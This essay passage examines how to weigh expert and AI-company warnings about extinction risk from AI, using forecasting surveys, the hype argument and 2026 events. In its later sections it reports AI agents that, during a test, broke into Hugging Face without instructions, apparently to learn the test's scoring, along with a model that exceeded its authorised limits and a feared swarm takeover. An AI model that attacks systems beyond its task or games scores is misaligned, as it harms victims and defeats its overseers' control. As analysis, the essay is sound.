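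The extinction forecasts can hardly be scored. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.6% chance of surviving to 2100, and the experts gave it 97%. If humanity does survive, the likelihood ratio will be only about 1.03, so 78 years of waiting would provide almost no evidence about which group was right. There are also not a hundred comparable chances of extinction against which to check a forecast of 3%.

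The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a panel called LEAP that regularly asks experts about AI, which should produce a longer record, but its results need careful reading. After criticism, the Institute corrected a figure in *Introducing LEAP* that looked like a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. The average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would say progress most resembled the "rapid" scenario. An expert who was sure progress would be slower, but expected a quarter of the panel to disagree, could have given much the same answer.

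### Goldman's tests

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a layperson can choose between disagreeing experts without becoming one. He proposed looking at the experts' arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and at how many other experts agree with them.

Goldman thought a layperson who couldn't follow an argument could still notice whether each side answered the other. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project says an AI system could trick someone into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a computer scientist who also has a doctorate in microbiology, replies that the attempt would probably fail, because every part of a virus has to come together in the right order and conditions. Larsen's scenario explains who would do the laboratory work, but doesn't address how hard it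 is. Xing is describing a task that is hard for people, while the warning is about systems much more capable than people. Since neither answers the other, Goldman's test gives a listener little reason to prefer either man.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raises the more general objection that a scientific claim must be open to disproof. The concerned group in the adversarial collaboration partly met this standard by naming findings that would lower its estimate of the risk. But those findings would have lowered it only slightly, so most of the claim remains untested.

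In Goldman's scheme, agreement among experts, as among other witnesses, counts only if they formed their opinions at least partly independently. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an extreme case of borrowed opinion, in which 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their median was 10%, and the middle 90% of their estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. The models probably learned the figure from published surveys, so their agreement adds nothing to the evidence. Some researchers may also have picked up 10% from Hinton or from headlines about earlier surveys. In any case, 51% of researchers were above 10% and 49% below it, so counting how many are on each side doesn't settle much.

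Credentials don't settle the disagreement either. Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the same work, but Hinton and Bengio think the danger is serious and LeCun does not. The prize rewarded them for making machines learn, which is a different skill from predicting how societies will use them. No degree covers the whole question, because the answer depends on biology, politics and military planning as well as computing. Xing's doctorate, for example, is a reason to listen to him about viruses, but not about whether an AI system would try to make one.

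Both sides have interests at stake. Safety researchers get grants and attention if people think AI is dangerous, while engineers may lose projects if governments think so too. In Field's survey, agreement that the risks are overstated averaged 1.6 out of 5 among safety researchers, 3.3 among academics and 3.6 among people in industry. Academics usually have less money at stake than industry engineers, yet their answers were similar, which suggests that money isn't the main source of the disagreement. The averages are rough, though, because the survey included so few people from industry and safety research.

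Goldman expected track records to be especially useful because a layperson can sometimes check them. Someone who can't follow the calculations behind an eclipse prediction can still see whether the eclipse happens. Experts have a modestly better record than superforecasters on AI progress, but neither group has a record on extinction to check.

### Who becomes an expert on AI risk

People who specialize in a danger are usually the best informed about it, and on AI they are also the most worried. But they may have specialized because they were worried. Suppose 1,000 researchers hear the argument for AI catastrophe and 100 find it convincing. Fifty of those 100 go into safety research, along with 9 of the other 900. The new field has 59 members, and 50 of them (85%) believe in the danger. Nobody in this example has changed their mind since first hearing the argument, but an outsider might conclude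 that studying the danger convinced them.

Real samples show signs of this. About four in ten experts in the 2022 tournament had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with about one in ten superforecasters. The movement has long treated AI as a major risk. Most of Field's safety researchers came through a fellowship on AI safety. In 2026, Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including Geoffrey Irving, who put the chance of extinction at about one half. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative.

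Worried experts can fairly reply that the other 941 researchers in the example may have spent only ten minutes on the argument. If so, their doubts are weak evidence against it. Most scientists who have never studied volcanoes are not worried about any particular volcano, and nobody treats that as evidence against the volcanologists. Field's figures suggest that many AI researchers are similarly unfamiliar with the safety literature.

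The reply is weaker against the sceptics in the Institute's two projects, who were paid to consider the arguments and remained unconvinced. They are the best evidence that informed people can reject the warning. But they were also selected, for their success at forecasting events that mostly resemble earlier ones, which may favour people who expect the world to change slowly. A better test would recruit capable people with no stated view, randomly assign them to spend several months on either AI risk or another danger, and then compare their estimates.

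Until someone does that, a layperson has to decide how much weight to give each group, and the concerned group can raise his estimate substantially even if he thinks it is probably wrong. Suppose he thinks either the concerned group's 20% or the sceptics' 0.12% is right, and that the sceptics are nine times as likely to be right. His own estimate should be the weighted average, about 2.1%, with 2 percentage points of that coming from the concerned group.

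## How officials and critics have judged warnings from AI companies

A layperson deciding how much weight to give worried experts also has to consider that many of them build and sell AI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has said there is a 1 in 4 chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Some listeners take this as an admission, while others take it as marketing.

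### The hype argument

The argument that it is a sales pitch has two versions. The advertising version goes like this:

1. Someone who says a product could destroy humanity implies that it is very powerful.
2. Customers and investors pay more for powerful products.
3. So AI companies profit from such warnings whether or not the danger is real.
4. A statement that someone would make whether or not it was true is no evidence.
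5. So the warnings are no evidence of danger.

In the regulation version, warnings lead to the third step by prompting governments to write rules. Rules that a rich company can afford to follow may shut out start-ups and freely shared models.

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that takes a company's boasts at face value. The AI researcher Andrew Ng said in 2023 that large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models. Yann LeCun, who then worked for Meta, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of much the same thing. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy based on "fear-mongering". Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a similar argument from Brivael Le Pogam,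 co-founder of an AI video start-up, that rules aimed only at the leading laboratories would let those laboratories write the rules and shut out competitors. Several of these critics also have commercial interests. Meta, for example, was giving its models away and stood to lose from limits on doing so.

The first premise holds for only some warnings. A company that says its model can break into computers is describing a skill some customers would pay for. A warning that the company can't control its model describes a defect, which would give few banks a reason to buy it.

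AI companies have both called for regulation and opposed it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate in May 2023 to license the most capable models, but in August 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have required safety plans from developers of very expensive models. Google and Meta also opposed it, while Anthropic said, after winning amendments, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. If such rules mainly protected large companies, more of those companies should have supported the bill. A critic can reply that companies tend to support regulation in general but oppose specific bills.

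Some of the warnings also predate the products. Altman wrote in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Amodei published on AI's risks in 2016, five years before he helped found Anthropic. They probably did not invent these fears to sell chatbots, though commercial success may have affected which fears they now talk about.

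The weakest step is from the third premise to the fourth. A motive makes companies more likely to give a false warning, but they may still be more likely to warn when the danger is real. Suppose AI companies had a 90% chance of warning of catastrophe if the danger were real and a 60% chance if it were not. Someone who put the probability of real danger at 5% before hearing the warning should then raise it to about 7%, so the warning is weak evidence, as the critics suspect, but not a reason to feel safer.

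In each case, the listener needs to estimate how likely the speaker would be to give the warning if there were no danger. That depends on what the speaker stood to gain from the warning, what they lost by giving it, and whether anyone could have caught them exaggerating.

### GPT-2 and the extinction statement

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs. Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, helped develop it. The company said it would not release the full version because people might use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, but that it was unsure whether this was the right decision. Some researchers accused OpenAI of stirring up fear for publicity and preventing others from checking its work.

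The warning did OpenAI little harm beyond that criticism, and the attention was useful to OpenAI, which set up a profit-making company the next month. Outsiders couldn't test the full model until two graduate students copied it that August. OpenAI released larger and larger versions over the year and published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. A laboratory that only wanted attention could easily have done the same, so the warning was weak evidence of danger. The warning also concerned spam and propaganda rather than extinction, and people later used better models to produce both.

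The one-sentence statement of May 2023 said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and hundreds of academics. It did not commit the companies to any action and contained no claim that anyone could check. Six days earlier, Altman had said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the European Union's planned AI law, though he soon withdrew the threat. An executive could have signed the statement whether he was frightened, wanted to seem responsible or hoped to shift regulators' attention from current systems to future ones.

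Signatures from people with no AI products to sell were better evidence. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, had left Google that month so that he could speak freely. But the academics had mostly heard the same arguments, so their signatures were not independent evidence.

Officials responded quickly to the 2023 statement and the alarm around it. That November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from AI. Britain also founded an institute to test new models, which made later warnings easier to check.

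### Warnings that outsiders could test

In April 2026 Anthropic said a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company kept the model from the public and gave it to selected organisations so they could repair their software first.

Anthropic gave up sales by restricting the model, but it also looked far ahead of its rivals in the year it sold shares to the public. A company short of computing power might have restricted an expensive model anyway. Critics recalled GPT-2, but this time the people who maintained the software could examine the flaws, and Britain's institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, ran its own tests. The model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's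 network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulation had no defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected target.

The security company AISLE reported that much smaller models, when shown the relevant code, could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Finding that code among millions of lines is harder, but the result suggests that Mythos was a smaller advance than the announcement implied. The warning was largely right about what the model could do, although the tests provided no evidence about whether anyone would lose control of it.

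Three months later, in July, the issue was loss of control. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed a break-in to its systems. OpenAI then found that a large group of its AI agents had probably done it during a test of their hacking ability. Anthropic reported less severe incidents of its own. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations while they added safeguards, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026).

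This episode is hard to explain as advertising. The victim reported the break-in before OpenAI took responsibility, and OpenAI had to admit that its models had attacked a company without being instructed to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. A report like this would be very unlikely if nothing had happened, so people can be nearly certain that the incident occurred and still disagree about what it implies.

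### Employees who spoke out

Staff at AI companies have also given warnings, and their interests differ from those of their employers. An open letter by employees, "Pacing the Frontier", called for slower development. Signers of such a letter risk annoying their managers. They usually own shares too, but a slowdown that applied to every company might not hurt those shares much. The signatures can show that concern is common inside the companies, but not whether it is justified.

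Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after four months there, and wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it may kill everyone before the decade ends. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told her he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

Part of Coxon's claim was about his colleagues' beliefs, and some of them confirmed it. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making models behave as intended, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. An employee who only wanted to advertise Anthropic would be unlikely to admit that it had no plan. But Coxon did not reveal hidden facts about the danger, and he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic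 compromise on safety. In Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he rejects the label of whistleblower because he was only saying publicly what researchers say in private.

Critics called Coxon's exit part of a coordinated plot to win rules that favour the largest companies. Coxon says he decided alone and then asked people in the AI safety community for advice. That community did help spread his message, which may explain why more than 100 million people saw his post, but their help doesn't show whether the message is true or false.

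He also kept his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. At Stanford in November, the political scientist Robert Reich asked him whether this undermined his credibility. He replied, "I like money, bro," according to the NDTV article of that title. After some ridicule, he promised to give the shares' value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

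As a shareholder, Coxon stood to profit from talk of extinction if it makes AI companies more valuable, as the hype argument holds, but he was arguing against his own interests if it brings restrictions. Either way, his conduct is evidence about his sincerity but hardly any evidence about the risk of extinction. Daniel Kokotajlo gave stronger evidence of sincerity when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep his shares.

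### Executives who slowed down

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that the Hugging Face attack showed what a group of agents might do. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's.

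Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto describes reactions to the essay ranging from suspicion that it was a marketing ploy to the view that slowing down was nowhere near enough. The essay gives some support to the suspicion. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a rule that holds every company back could help the leading company keep its lead.

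Outsiders could partly check his factual claims. METR later examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. That supports his first reason. But the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, notes Amodei's admission that Anthropic chooses "what to include and omit" in its safety reports.

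Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The decision cost OpenAI sales and made the model look like a worse product, so it is hard to read as hype. However, nobody outside the company appears to have published a check of those tests.

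Amodei announced a sacrifice of his own on 30 November, saying Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. He called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved to safety and security work, though smaller research projects continued. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. Share prices rise for many reasons, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster. An outsider would also struggle to distinguish the delay from an ordinary schedule slip, but an embedded evaluator could find out which it was.

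In the same essay, Amodei asked Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic's own waiting period was 14 days. The shorter wait fits his argument that a company acting alone can't risk falling far behind, but he had so far practised much less restraint than he was asking Congress to require.

### How governments responded

In September, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown and said a strong and smart president was the only guardrail the United States needed. China's government called the American executives' concerns "fearmongering", and its president described the proposed slowdown as a "Cold War playbook", as Alberto reports. The Chinese response resembles the regulation version of the hype argument, applied to countries instead of companies.

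On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the agreement doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method. The accord doesn't show whether Trump believed the warnings. AP reports that he sees the industry as vital to international competition and the stock market, which would give him a reason to resist binding rules even if he took the danger seriously.

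Members of Congress were divided. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that dozens called for urgent action after Coxon's post. Some of the most vocal had already wanted action, including Senator Bernie Sanders, who proposed to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than people. One senior Democrat told Solender that anyone who makes such extreme predictions "usually undermines their credibility". Bovens and Hartmann's model predicts this loss of trust. The same lawmaker still supported a special committee on AI, partly because it would save staff the work of learning the subject.

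Warnings continued through the autumn. Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that he saw about an even chance of AI companies automating their own research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). After Meta's chief AI officer warned that people could lose control of superintelligence, Representative Yassamin Ansari asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to speak before Congress acted, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. She treated each warning as separate evidence, though many insiders have read the same papers and seen the same incidents.

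A warning can also become exaggerated as people repeat it. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), on a Senate speech of 2 December, says that Anthropic was halting development of its most advanced models over fears of losing control. Amodei had announced a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no incident had caused it, and he rejected a pause.

By early December Congress had passed no law in response. Democrats were due to take control in January, and AP lists proposals for safety standards, independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" to stop a model. Lawmakers had not agreed on which of these to adopt or whether federal rules should override state rules. In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September for a broad AI bill and a single regulator, a week after a government update on AI listed no bill on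 the most advanced systems.

### What persuades legislators

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, described its meetings with British politicians in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). It found that most politicians knew little about AI beyond occasionally using a chatbot, and had few staff and very little time. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had publicly backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

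The list of supporters is public, but the explanation for their support comes from ControlAI's own account of its campaign. Politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more open to the message than those who decline, and they risk little by signing a statement. Still, the account suggests that many legislators had neither accepted nor rejected the warning, because nobody had explained it to them.

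A field experiment gives firmer evidence about what gets officials' attention. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff (2023) worked with a think tank that emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. Some received a story about a person harmed by AI, and others received expert information. Legislators in both groups were more likely to click on links and seek further material than those who received a plain message about the think tank, and the stories worked about as well as the expert information. However, the experiment measured interest in AI policy, which doesn't show whether legislators would believe a warning about extinction.

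### How much evidence to wait for

In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs for a large group of governments, described an "evidence dilemma" for officials. Governments that act before the evidence is strong may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait, a new AI ability may appear so suddenly that they have no time to prepare.

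*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, argues that a high standard of proof favours inaction, because companies decide what to disclose about their models, some harms are much easier to measure than others, and researchers can collect more evidence about familiar harms than about unprecedented ones. The paper compares demands for more proof to the tobacco industry's tactics. It proposes 15 policy goals, mostly to help governments learn about AI, such as registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

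Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2025), writing in *Science*, put more emphasis on evidence as the basis for policy. They want governments to consider marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with a search engine or older software. But they also want governments to help produce the missing evidence by encouraging tests before release, requiring more openness and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws.

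The two groups therefore agree on much of what to do first, but they differ over who should bear the burden of proof when evidence remains scarce. Casper and colleagues are right that nobody can produce a record of past extinctions, so a government that insists on one would never act. But dangers that don't exist also lack evidence, so their argument doesn't help officials decide which imagined harm to guard against.

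Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable for governments to use. They prefer measures that would be worthwhile across a wide range of views about the danger. The expected-cost rule supports similar measures but still uses the estimates. Compulsory incident reports are inexpensive and would help even if AI never threatened anyone's survival, so justifying them takes little evidence of extinction risk. A permanent ban on superintelligence might prevent the cures for major diseases that Amodei expects from AI, so it should require much more evidence.

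### From a break-in to extinction

Now that investigators have confirmed that AI agents attacked a company without instructions, a hearer may wonder how much more probable extinction has become. Probability theory sets a limit. If *H* is the claim that AI will cause extinction and *E* is the incident, then

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*) ≤ P(*H*) / P(*E*)

Suppose that before July someone put the risk of extinction from AI at 2% and the chance of an incident like this one within the year at 50%. After the incident, his estimate of the extinction risk can rise to at most 4%. If he had put the chance of the incident at only 5%, his estimate could rise as high as 40%, but only if the incident was almost certain in a world where AI later causes extinction. People who had expected AI agents to do nothing outside their instructions therefore have the most reason to revise their estimates.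 They may also be tempted to believe in hindsight that they had expected the incident.

The incident is good evidence that hundreds of agents can work together to pursue a goal in ways their developers did not intend. It is much weaker evidence about the later steps, such as whether agents could resist people determined to stop them, or would try to harm anyone when no test score was at stake. OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it identified them.

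Amodei fills part of this gap by extrapolating. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over enough computers to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is more useful than an undated warning because outsiders can test new models for that ability by September 2027. His extrapolation assumes that agents will become more capable but behave just as badly, which is uncertain now that companies have strong reasons to fix the problem. Even an internet breakdown on that scale would leave nearly everyone alive.

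Whether the summer's attacks came from uncontrollable technology or ordinary negligence matters a great deal for the risk of extinction, though Alberto considers it irrelevant. If engineers simply left a test environment badly sealed, better seals should prevent most repetitions. But if training reliably produces agents that will break any rule to raise a score, sealing the environment only hides the problem until the agents are clever enough to get out.

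People can also be too reassured by an incident that ends well. In experiments by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008), participants judged the manager of a space mission that had escaped failure by luck almost as favourably as one whose mission had gone smoothly. People could easily be reassured in the same way by a swarm that stops at a data breach. The models that companies train after spending a year trying to prevent such attacks will provide a better test. If those agents still attack targets that nobody gave them, carelessness will be a much less convincing explanation.
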